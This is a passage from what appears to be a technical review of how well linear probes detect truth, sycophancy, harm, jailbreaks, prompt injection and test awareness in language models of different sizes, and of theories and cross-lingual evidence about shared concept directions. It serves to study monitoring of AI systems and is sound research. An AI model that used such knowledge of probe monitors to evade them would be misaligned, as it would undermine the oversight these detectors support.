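Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, which would make it readable in earlier layers. The 14B result doesn't support this. Its best layer is the first of 48, and Manek took each direction from a layer's input at the answer token. The first layer's input is just that token's entry in the model's lookup table, so it depends only on which answer was chosen, such as A or B, and not on the question. A direction made from such entries can't represent being tested. Its AUROC of 0.754 presumably comes from differences in vocabulary between the two groups of test prompts. If a cue like that can produce one of the higher scores in the table, neither the rising trend nor the falling one is good evidence about how models represent evaluation.

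## Whether the gain survives when width and knowledge are held fixed

Across the Qwen2.5 family, width grows roughly as N^0.44, where N is the parameter count. If probe error falls as N^(−0.216), it also falls roughly as one over the square root of width, so the seven models fit both descriptions. Adding more families doesn't help much to separate the two. Wu and Wei predicted the error of each of their 20 models from the other 19, using one measure of size at a time. The table gives the typical miss in the natural logarithm of the error, so 0.2 means being off by about 22%.

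| Measure of size | Miss, all six tasks | Miss, truth only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.216 | 0.187 |
| Width | 0.219 | 0.156 |
| Weights in the all-layer probe | 0.225 | 0.171 |
| Layers | 0.295 | 0.251 |

Width predicts about as well as parameter count on the six tasks and better on truth, though that lead is too small to favour width. If parameter count drove the trend and width merely grew with it, width should predict worse. Size trends alone can't separate the effects of the two.

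The gain is harder to attribute to depth. Depth is the worst predictor, and adding it to the parameter count makes the predictions slightly worse. Wu and Wei also include three pairs of models with equal depth, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. Averaged over pairs and tasks, the all-layer probe's error is about 30% lower on the larger model, which is the drop the size law predicts from the parameter counts. But width more than doubles between Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, so a test of width needs different models.

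### Two models of equal width

Qwen2.5 14B and 32B both have a width of 5,120. If probes do better on larger models because the hidden states have more entries, they should do equally well on these two. If the advantage comes from more general concepts or more stored facts, probes should do better on the 32B model. The 72B model is a useful comparison because it is 60% wider than the 32B and has 2.2 times as many parameters, the same ratio as between the 32B and the 14B.

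The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needs to reach two levels of error.

| Task | 14B, error 0.15 | 32B | 72B | 14B, error 0.10 | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 170 | 120 | 36 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 740 | 440 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 780 |
| Truth | 3,700 | 6,800 | 790 | 17,000 | 9,900 | 2,900 |
| Policy violation | 8,300 | 5,400 | 2,800 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 88,000 |
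| Prompt injection | 680 | 460 | 79 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Jailbreak | 12,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The 32B model needs fewer labels than the 14B in eleven of the twelve comparisons, so most of these tasks show a gain without any extra width. For an error of 0.10, the step to 32B and the step to 72B each cut the labels needed by almost half (geometric mean over tasks). For an error of 0.15, the step to 32B cuts them by about a quarter and the step to 72B by about 70%. Extra width may therefore help when labels are scarce, although the 72B model also has more layers.

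Truth is the exception. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth is about 7% higher on the 32B model than on the 14B. (Wu and Wei report that the error rises at one step between neighbouring sizes, and only the step from 14B to 32B fits how close each model is to the fitted line.) But the last-token probe's error on truth falls at every step in the family, and by at least 10% from 14B to 32B.

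The last-token result is the cleaner comparison because its probe has 5,120 weights on both models. The all-layer probe has 245,760 weights on the 14B and 327,680 on the 32B, which has more layers. Still, this is only one pair of models, and errors at neighbouring sizes vary around the trend.

### More training at the same width

Snapshots of one model taken during training all have the same width, depth and parameter count. If width explained the gain, probe error should stay flat during training. On OLMo-3 32B, the last-token probe's truth error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first training stage and 0.072 in the released model. The early 32B snapshot also had a higher error than the finished OLMo-3 7B, whose error had fallen similarly during training, so a large, wide model isn't enough without the training.

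This rules out width as the only cause of lower probe error, but it doesn't separate concepts from knowledge, since a model learns both during pre-training. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, gives a better hint because it uses far less text and presumably adds few facts about film directors or military branches. Yet with 100,000 labels, probe error on truth was 0.60 to 0.87 times as high for the Qwen2.5 assistant models as for the base models, at all seven sizes. Under the fitted law, the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway to its floor fell from 281 to 16 for a model with one billion parameters.

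A drop that large suggests that truth became much easier to find in the hidden state without much gain in the model's knowledge. But the drop could also come from where Wu and Wei's last-token probe reads, which is a formatting token at the start of the assistant's turn. Assistant models are trained to reply from that point, while base models' training has done less to make them gather information there. Not every model improved, either. The post-trained Qwen3.5 27B had an error of 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the base models' trend gives for its size.

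### Facts that a small model already gets right

If larger models have an advantage because they know more, the advantage should shrink on facts that even the smallest model knows. Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset comes close to testing this. They asked the assistant version of Qwen2.5 0.5B whether each statement in a pair was true, and kept the pair only if the model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one.

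Probe error still fell with size, and more steeply than on the unfiltered truth data. On the fitted lines, it fell about eightfold between the 0.5B and 72B models, from 0.15 to 0.02, compared with about threefold for truth. Width can't explain all of this either, because reaching an error of 0.05 on sycophancy took 20,000 labels on the 14B model but 2,700 on the 32B, which has the same width.

However, the filter is a weak test of knowledge. Of about 576,000 pairs, 71,708 passed, or 12%. Random guessing would pass 25%. A model with no knowledge of the facts that answered "yes" 85% of the time would pass 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. The pass rate alone therefore can't show that the 0.5B model had learned any of the facts it got right.

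Wu and Wei report how many pairs a model got right, but not how many it got exactly backwards. The second number would help a great deal, because a model that is guessing gets as many pairs exactly backwards as exactly right. Subtracting the backward pairs from the correct ones would therefore estimate how many it got right without guessing.

In the earlier calculation, a model that knows a share q of the facts has an error of (1 − q)²/2. An error of 0.15 therefore corresponds to knowing about 45% of the filtered facts, and an error of 0.02 to knowing 80%. If a little over half of the passes were lucky, greater knowledge could still account for the whole trend. It could also account for the steeper slope, because filtering may remove many obscure facts that even the 72B model doesn't know, which would lower the largest models' error the most.

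Mixture-of-experts models give some indirect support to the knowledge explanation. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B had a truth error of 0.044. The family's trend gives 0.028 for its total parameter count and 0.089 for its active parameters, those it uses per token, so the measured error was closer to the value for the total. Gemma 4 26B-A4B showed the same pattern. This is roughly what one would expect if stored facts matter most, and if total parameters limit how many facts a model can store while active parameters limit how much it can compute with them. But the total parameter count could also affect how well a model represents truth, so this inference is uncertain.

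### Comparing models at equal dimension

If larger models have an advantage only because their probes have more inputs, compressing every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions should erase it.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold* for 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. They probed whether a given answer to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions was correct. They used partial least squares, which uses the labels to find the directions that covary most with correctness. On standardised data, the first of these is the difference-in-means direction. The table gives the AUROC for the two smallest subspaces of interest and for an ordinary full-width probe.

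| Model | 1 dimension | 5 dimensions | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.864 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.896 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.893 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.949 | 0.95 |

With a single dimension, AUROC still rises from 0.718 on the smallest model to 0.927 on the largest. Most of that rise can't be attributed to size, because every model below one billion parameters is an old GPT-2 base model and all the others are assistants. Within families, the larger model still scores higher, but by less. The gain from Qwen2 1.5B to 7B is only 0.014.

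The control is also incomplete because it equalises the number of inputs to the final probe but not the amount of information available to it. Cho and colleagues searched the full hidden state for these directions, so a wider model still had more dimensions to combine.

They use "dimension" in three senses, and only two concern correctness:

- The intrinsic dimension describes the whole cloud of hidden states, whatever their labels. It was 8 to 12 at the best layers.
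- The discriminative dimension is the number of label-fitted directions that gives the best probe, which was 2 to 8.
- The causal dimension is the number of directions that must be swapped between a correct and an incorrect example to flip the predicted label most reliably. It was at most 5 in the five models they tested.

The two largest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, both score highest with two dimensions, but this is weak evidence that larger models represent correctness in fewer dimensions, because their scores with two, three and four dimensions are practically identical. The best number also depends on the amount of data, since each extra dimension adds a weight that the probe must estimate from 817 questions. In a separate run on Qwen2 7B, the best number was 12.

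Cho and colleagues also ran a transfer test at five dimensions, which bears more directly on abstraction. They fitted probes on several question sets and tested them on a held-out set. Average AUROC was 0.848 on Qwen2 1.5B and 0.905 on Qwen2 7B. Probes fitted on the test sets themselves improved by about as much, from 0.87 to 0.93, so the gap between the two kinds of probe stayed at roughly 0.02. (When the probes fitted on the test sets used eight dimensions, they scored 0.90 and 0.93, and the gap narrowed slightly.) Probes on the larger model clearly do better on new question sets, but mainly because correctness is easier to decode from that model on every set.

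For probes fitted only on TruthfulQA, extra width hurt transfer. Compressing Qwen2 7B's 3,584 dimensions to five raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions and from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions. Comparing model sizes at full width can therefore understate how well concepts transfer in wide models, rather than overstate it as the width objection implies.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compressed hidden states more strictly, using no labels and keeping only the 16 directions along which the states varied most. The probes read the hidden state before a model began its answer and predicted whether the answer would be correct. To measure what the hidden state added, Kazei subtracted the accuracy of the best classifier that used only the question from the probes' accuracy.

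On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the margin was 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3 4B, a difference within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 24.9. Kazei suggests that this is due to Llama's post-training, in which its developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. At equal dimension, model family therefore affected the margin far more than a doubling of size did. This evidence is limited, because both Qwen models are small and predicting one's own mistakes is a different task from judging a statement.

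### Untrained models and corrected similarity scores

Larger models may do better because a wider hidden state can retain more of its input, and compression doesn't fully rule this out. An untrained network of the same width and architecture is a better control. If width explains the advantage, most of it should disappear once a researcher subtracts the untrained networks' results.

Lin and colleagues used this control in the brain-scan study mentioned earlier, where the benefit of larger models shrank or even reversed. They measured how much trained models added to the predictions of untrained models with matching dimensions, and this contribution from training sometimes shrank with size. López-Cardona and colleagues review that study along with others more favourable to learned structure. In one, the match between models and brain scans improved during training, and in another it persisted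 after controlling for individual words and for how well a model predicts text.

The lesson applies to some safety probes more than others. An untrained 72B model has no information about which branch of the military someone served in, so its random features shouldn't help a truth probe much. They could help more with a probe for general harm, where a few words in the request determine the label. Wu and Wei's earliest snapshot had 10,000 steps of training, so their results don't include an untrained model as a control.

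A similar correction has changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which different models converge on the same representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that both width and depth can inflate the scores that researchers use to compare models. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. A simple calculation shows the problem. For two models whose hidden states are independent random noise of width d, measured on n inputs, the expected score is approximately

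CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two models that have nothing in common would get a similarity score of 0.47 at a width of 896 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real hidden states vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling how inputs were paired across the two models and using the shuffled scores as a baseline. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances between them did not. Neighbour overlap has an advantage because its chance level doesn't depend on width. If each input has 10 neighbours among 1,000 others, two random lists share about 1% of their entries on average.

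Huh and colleagues' main evidence used nearest neighbours, so it holds up better than the broader claim of a shared global geometry. That claim is still unsettled, though. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that corrected CKA still rises with language-model size when one prepares the data as Huh and colleagues did. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* finds global agreement in the tree that links all the inputs with the shortest total distance, even where the distances differ.

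Models can converge on the same neighbourhoods without sharing a general truth direction, so neighbour agreement doesn't guarantee that a linear truth probe will generalise. Suppose that in one model, statements about cities and statements about numbers form two distant clusters, and one direction separates true from false in both. A second model is identical except that the number cluster is flipped, so its true and false statements change places. Every statement's neighbours are in its own cluster and stay the same, so a neighbour score doesn't change. But a truth probe fitted on cities ranks every pair of number statements correctly in the first model and backwards in the second.

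### The missing experiment

Probe error can fall without greater width. It fell during training with the architecture unchanged, and on most tasks probes needed fewer labels on the larger of two equally wide models. Greater knowledge could still explain much of the trend. The few transfer results at equal dimension don't clearly show that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data narrows.

A stronger test could combine the separate controls using only Wu and Wei's truth data and the seven Qwen2.5 models. A researcher could ask the 0.5B model about each fact in several wordings, keep only the facts it gets right far more consistently than it would by guessing, and check that the larger models know them too. Random projections, which use no labels, could then compress every model's hidden states to 896 dimensions. The researcher would compare a probe transferred to a new relation, in both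 plain and negated form, with a probe fitted on that relation, using untrained models as a baseline.

If larger models form more general concepts, the gap in error between the transferred probe and the probe fitted on the test relation should shrink with size. If larger models have mainly learned more facts, both errors should barely change with size when every model has learned the facts being tested. If truth directions remain tied to context, the fitted probe may improve with size while the transferred probe falls further behind it.

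## Why training could produce shared linear directions

Theories of how models learn suggest what that experiment might find, but they can't replace it. Such a theory has to explain why a model would represent a concept as a direction and why it would use the same direction in different contexts. To account for the trend, the theory must also give model size a role, which is often small or indirect.

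### Directions from next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from a model's last step. Let f(x) be the final hidden state for a text x, and g(y) the vector for token y in the output matrix. The model gives y the score f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

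log[P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

One explanation assumes that texts and tokens reflect hidden yes/no variables, such as whether someone is royal or female. A text settles some of these variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to a royal person, but not whether that person is male or female. The values of all the variables together determine the next token.

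Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, the odds of male to female are 3 to 2, whatever the other variables are. A well-trained model then gives "king" against "queen" the same odds as "man" against "woman", so for every such text

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) = log 1.5

The two difference vectors can differ only in parts of the space that these texts never reach. In the rest of the space, they are the same vector, which is the direction for gender.

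In real text, the odds of male to female vary with the topic. Jiang and colleagues' main argument doesn't require constant odds because it considers texts that establish gender. After such a text, either "king" or "queen" should have a probability near zero. A probability ratio of one in a million requires a difference in scores of about 13.8, and a ratio of zero would require an infinite difference. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps that reduce its prediction error, therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". Each step adds some of the hidden state for male texts to this difference and subtracts some of the hidden state for female texts. The difference between "man" and "woman" is updated with the same two hidden states, so any initial disagreement in direction becomes negligible as both differences grow, and the cosine between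 them approaches 1.

The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven variables, the average cosines were at least 0.97. The agreement was much weaker in LLaMA-2 7B. For pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, the change in hidden state had an average cosine of 0.042 with the matching difference between output vectors, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs.

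The theorems don't include model size. When Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated models fewer dimensions than there were variables, the directions became only slightly less aligned. A larger model might still fit the theory better, but only indirectly, because it predicts the odds more accurately. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees apply only to the last layer, whereas truth probes usually work best in earlier layers. The amount of relevant text may matter more than model size. In a study that Lee and colleagues summarise, GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not of rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

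### Why a model would keep track of truth

Jiang and colleagues' argument works for concepts that can be identified from the next token. The truth of a finished sentence can't be, so their argument doesn't explain why a model would represent it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that represents "the moon landing was a hoax" as false can then assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

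They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles with labelled events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that two meetings were cancelled would count as a cluster of false events.

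Their toy model shows how the incentive could work. Each training example contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, like "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the loss on the last token by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

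The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A network with one attention layer can check the first pair as follows:

1. For the subject, it adds the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject.
2. For the attribute, it adds the subject it has memorised and subtracts the attribute.
3. If the pair is true, these four terms cancel. If it is false, they remain and make the hidden state longer.
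4. A normalisation step divides the hidden state by its length, so all its other entries end up smaller after a false pair.

One of those entries is a constant that marks the token's position. If every memorised association has strength 1, the vector's squared length at the first attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, that entry becomes 1/√2 (0.71) for true pairs and 1/√3 (0.58) for false ones, so a probe on it alone would classify every pair correctly.

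No linear probe could do this before normalisation, because the hidden states for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. This is the same obstacle as in case 1 of the two-dimensional example.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version with 512 subjects, a width of 256 and 99% true examples. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and it then still predicted the right second attribute after a false first pair. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the right answer after false pairs. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences went through the same two phases.

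The results were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, whose training snapshots are public. The researchers gave it factual statements after either true or false context. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly, how accurately a probe classified the context as true or false, and how much higher the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was after false context than after true context.

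| Training step | Completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

As in the toy model, memorisation rose quickly and then levelled off, while false context kept making the model more uncertain. But the phases overlapped, with the probe improving while the model was still memorising most of its facts. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So the incentive may be real even if large models don't respond to it through the toy model's mechanism. Llama 3 8B was sensitive to context,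 as expected. It gave the right answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

Width matters little in this account, since the toy model developed the signal at every width tested except the smallest, 32. Knowledge matters more, because a model can't identify "Rome" as the wrong capital of France unless it has learned that the capital is Paris. Greater knowledge may therefore be a condition for a better truth representation rather than a rival explanation of the trend. But the account doesn't yet explain a direction that covers many topics. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their natural-language models on one relation, such as where someone works, and left transfer between relations to later research.

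### When contexts come to share one direction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a condition for sharing. They consider items with two properties, such as shape and colour, and ask how closely the direction from circles to squares for red items matches the one for blue items. The set-up resembles Bürger and colleagues' account of truth and negation. One part of the hidden state, S, depends on shape alone, like G. Another part, the interaction I, reverses its relation to shape when the colour changes, like P. If S and I are perpendicular and ν is the ratio of their squared lengths, |I|²/|S|², the cosine between the two directions is

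α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

This is the earlier formula for the truth and association features in a different notation.

The new result is an exact solution for how α changes during training. In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, the final ratio is √(νₓν_y), where νₓ is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y is the ratio in the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. The two directions end up less than 90 degrees apart if νₓν_y is below 1, and they become identical if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction.

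With L hidden layers, the final ratio becomes

ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

If the inputs have νₓ = 4, so that their two directions have a cosine of −0.6, and the targets have ν_y = 0.01, one hidden layer raises the cosine to 0.67 and three raise it to 0.91. Depth therefore makes a concept more general if the concept is more consistent across contexts in the targets than in the inputs, while width does not appear in the formula.

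Nonlinear steps make sharing harder. In networks with ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero, perfectly consistent targets give a fully shared direction only if νₓ is at most 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that some kinds of nonlinear step can't raise a positive α and usually lower it. When they replaced such a step in a small Gemma 4 model, α rose as predicted for all 18 language-pair concepts they tested, but probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on new examples.

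A language model's training targets are the text that comes next. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis, a false statement would make further false statements more probable whether or not it contains a "not", so these targets might depend on truth in a consistent way. If so, the theory predicts more general truth directions in deeper models. Wu and Wei's results show little sign of a separate effect of depth, which was the worst predictor of probe error, but their probes mostly measured decodability. The theory's setting also differs greatly from a real transformer, and Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets can contain a lot of interaction.

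### How width makes a concept easier to read

Greater width can make a concept easier to probe even if training never makes the concept more general. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of many features, each with its own direction of length 1. A probe can read a concept by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the concept's direction. The concept itself contributes 1 to the result, and every other active feature contributes its overlap with that direction.

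The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average in a space with d dimensions. The overlap between two random unit vectors therefore has an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√d. Variances add, so 100 other features of unit strength produce noise with a standard deviation of √(100/d), which is 0.33 at a width of 896 and 0.11 at 8,192. If the noise is roughly normal, this increase in width reduces the chance that a state without the concept scores higher than one with it from about 1.7% to practically zero, with no change to the concept itself.

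Nearly perpendicular directions are also easy to mistake for learned structure. Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts that unrelated concepts will be nearly perpendicular, and they found this in LLaMA-2. But Lee and colleagues recount that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too in spaces with so many dimensions, which weakened earlier evidence of this kind.

Interference is large enough to affect the measured trend. On Wu and Wei's truth data, the error of a probe on a single hidden state falls from about 0.26 on Qwen2.5 0.5B to about 0.06 on the 72B model. If interference caused all the error on the small model and only the width changed, the error would fall to about 0.03. It would fall only to the measured 0.06 if the 72B model also had about 50% more active features, which seems plausible for a model that represents more.

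This calculation probably overstates the benefit of width, because a probe with many labels can tilt its weights away from the features that interfere most. Real features also aren't random directions. Interference can't be the whole explanation, since probe error also fell during training at a fixed width. Still, unlike Cover's theorem, interference gives a reason for wider models to do better on new examples.

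### Prediction and geometry in narrow models

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) reported a more abrupt effect of width. Xu tested whether the distances between hidden states reflect the part of the space that the output matrix uses to choose the next token more than random parts of the same size. In Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less, this alignment weakened in the late layers during training, even while the models' predictions kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout.

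Xu traced the loss of alignment to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the part the output matrix reads. Removing them restored the alignment, so the narrow models still had the predictive structure, hidden by larger variation. A linear probe can ignore such variation if it has enough labels, so narrow models should need more labels, as Wu and Wei found. The variation would be a bigger problem for methods like PCA that look for the largest differences between hidden states.

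Width may not be the cause, though. The narrow group ends with the 410M model and the wide group starts with the 1B model, so parameter count separates the groups equally well. Depth is a less likely cause, because the 1B model has 16 layers and the 410M model has 24. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also found that in Pythia-1.4B, one of the wide models, probes on the final layer fell further behind probes on the best layer as training progressed. That study measured decodability, so it doesn't contradict Xu, but it suggests that width doesn't keep every kind of information decodable in late layers.

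In November, Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* and dropped the claim about width from its main argument. After "She poured the milk into the", a tiny change in the hidden state can decide between "cup" and "glass". In the new version's tests on ten models, changes along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least moved the scores less than random changes of equal length, but affected the predicted probabilities several times as much. A distance-based measure can therefore miss structure that matters for prediction, so the May result is only tentative evidence that width preserves that structure.

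### Why transfer error mixes the two effects

A formula from Yang and colleagues shows how width and abstraction can combine. Fit a probe on red items and test it on blue ones. If the scores are roughly normal, then

transfer error ≈ Φ(−αr)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The error is the share of items the probe misclassifies when its threshold is halfway between the two groups. r is half the distance between blue circles and blue squares, divided by the noise along the probe's direction. A probe fitted on blue items has α = 1. Less interference raises r, and a more general concept raises α.

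| Model | α | r | Error, probe fitted on blue | Error, probe fitted on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Four times as wide | 0.5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Same width, more general | 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Quadrupling the width halves the noise from interference, which lowers the transfer error exactly as much as doubling α does. The gap between the two probes also shrinks, from almost 14 percentage points to about 2, even though the directions for red and blue items stay 60 degrees apart. A shrinking gap is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction than it appears.

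Researchers can separate the effects by converting each error into the number of standard deviations that would produce it, then dividing the transferred probe's number by the fitted probe's. In the narrow model, the transferred probe's 15.9% error corresponds to 1 standard deviation and the fitted probe's 2.3% to 2, so α is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the wider model, but 1 in the more general one. This method assumes that the noise is similar along both probes' directions, which researchers would have to check. Since a larger model can be both wider and more general, a study of size should report this ratio alongside the raw errors.

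## Whether larger models share concepts across languages

If larger models form more general concepts, they should represent more concepts the same way across languages. Translations are a demanding test of this because they keep most of a text's meaning while changing almost every token.

### One circuit in three languages

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a kind of feature dictionary, they traced the circuit behind each answer, meaning the chain of features that influence one another on the way to the output:

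1. Features for smallness and for oppositeness become active. They are mostly the same features in all three languages.
2. Together, they activate features for largeness.
3. Other features, which track the language of the prompt, select the word for "large" in that language.

Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. The researchers also replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. This is evidence that the languages share a mechanism, but the replacement had to be six times its normal strength, so it doesn't show that the model normally operates in that range. The largeness features pushed more directly towards English words than towards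 French or Chinese ones, so English still had a special role.

### Measuring the overlap

To go beyond single examples, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their translations and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. Their measure is

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

Suppose an English paragraph activates 200 features, its French translation activates 180, and 100 of these features are active in both. Together the two texts activate 280 distinct features, so the overlap is 100/280, or 0.36. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 180 features but shares only 40 with the English one, the overlap is 40/340, or 0.12. Anthropic used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

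Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where shared spelling can't explain it. The overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle ones.

This is a large difference, but two models can't establish a trend with size, especially when their training may also differ. Each model has its own feature dictionary, and if a dictionary splits one concept into an English feature and a French one, the measured overlap falls even though the hidden states are unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only part of the model's computation and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

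Overlap also depends on how many features are active. If each text activates a random share p of the dictionary, the expected overlap is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.01 when p is 2% and 0.11 when p is 20%. More features can be active in a longer text, so two long texts should overlap more than two short ones, even when they are unrelated.

In the September 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, a series of research notes from Anthropic, two researchers returned to the data and reported that overlap between translations increases with text length. They considered two explanations. Features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in the text or fire weakly by mistake, might dominate the score. Or the model might build up a fuller understanding as it reads, and this understanding might be less tied to one language.

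They tested this on English and French paragraphs by comparing first sentences with first sentences and last with last. On average, the last sentences aren't longer than the first, so length alone can't raise their overlap. Active features usually overlapped more for translated last sentences than for translated first sentences, but for unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less in the last sentences. We would expect this if context makes the active features more specific to the subject, and features for position in the text wouldn't produce it.

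The test makes a pure artefact unlikely, but we still can't tell how much of the original rise came from longer texts activating more features. Subtracting the overlap of unrelated texts at each length would help estimate this. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary results, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Support from open models

Earlier work on open models covers more sizes. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, gave 100 Bible verses in several languages to five BLOOM models with between 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOM is a multilingual family from 2022, and all five sizes learned from the same collection of text, which makes this a cleaner comparison of sizes than Anthropic's. For each verse, they averaged the activity of the neurons in the feed-forward steps over all tokens, then computed the cosine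 similarity between verses. They used two scores:

- **Semantic alignment** is the average similarity between translations minus the average similarity between unrelated verses in different languages.
- **Language specificity** is the average similarity between unrelated verses in the same language minus the same baseline.

Larger BLOOM models had higher semantic alignment and lower language specificity. They were also better at choosing between English endings for a story told in another language. The trends were similar as LLaMA-2 increased in size from 7B to 13B to 70B, and as the 7.1B BLOOM model's training progressed.

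The subtraction removes any similarity that all verses share. But the Bible is an awkward choice, because many translations of it are probably in the training data. A larger model may have memorised more of them, and could link two versions of a famous verse without representing ordinary sentences similarly across languages.

The models also had some neurons specific to particular languages. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the 3.1% of neurons in BLOOM 7.1B that they had linked to Indonesian, perplexity rose about sixteenfold on Indonesian but by at most 6% on the other languages. The neurons they had linked to Arabic were much less specific, and switching them off raised perplexity by at least 47% in every language.

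Grammar provides a more controlled example of sharing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, then found the 32 dictionary features that most influenced each probe. The overlap between languages reached 50%, which means two languages shared about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the most widely shared quarter of multilingual features cut the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 8B to 64%, almost as low as the 61% after removing all of them.

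The overlap was about as large in Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, as in Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. A balanced mixture of languages therefore doesn't seem necessary for shared grammatical features at this size. However, the overlap may be overstated because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the dictionaries on mostly English text. If a dictionary has few features for Turkish or Hindi, those languages have to be represented largely with features learned from English. The study also can't show whether sharing increases with model size, because both models are the same size.

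### Subject-verb agreement

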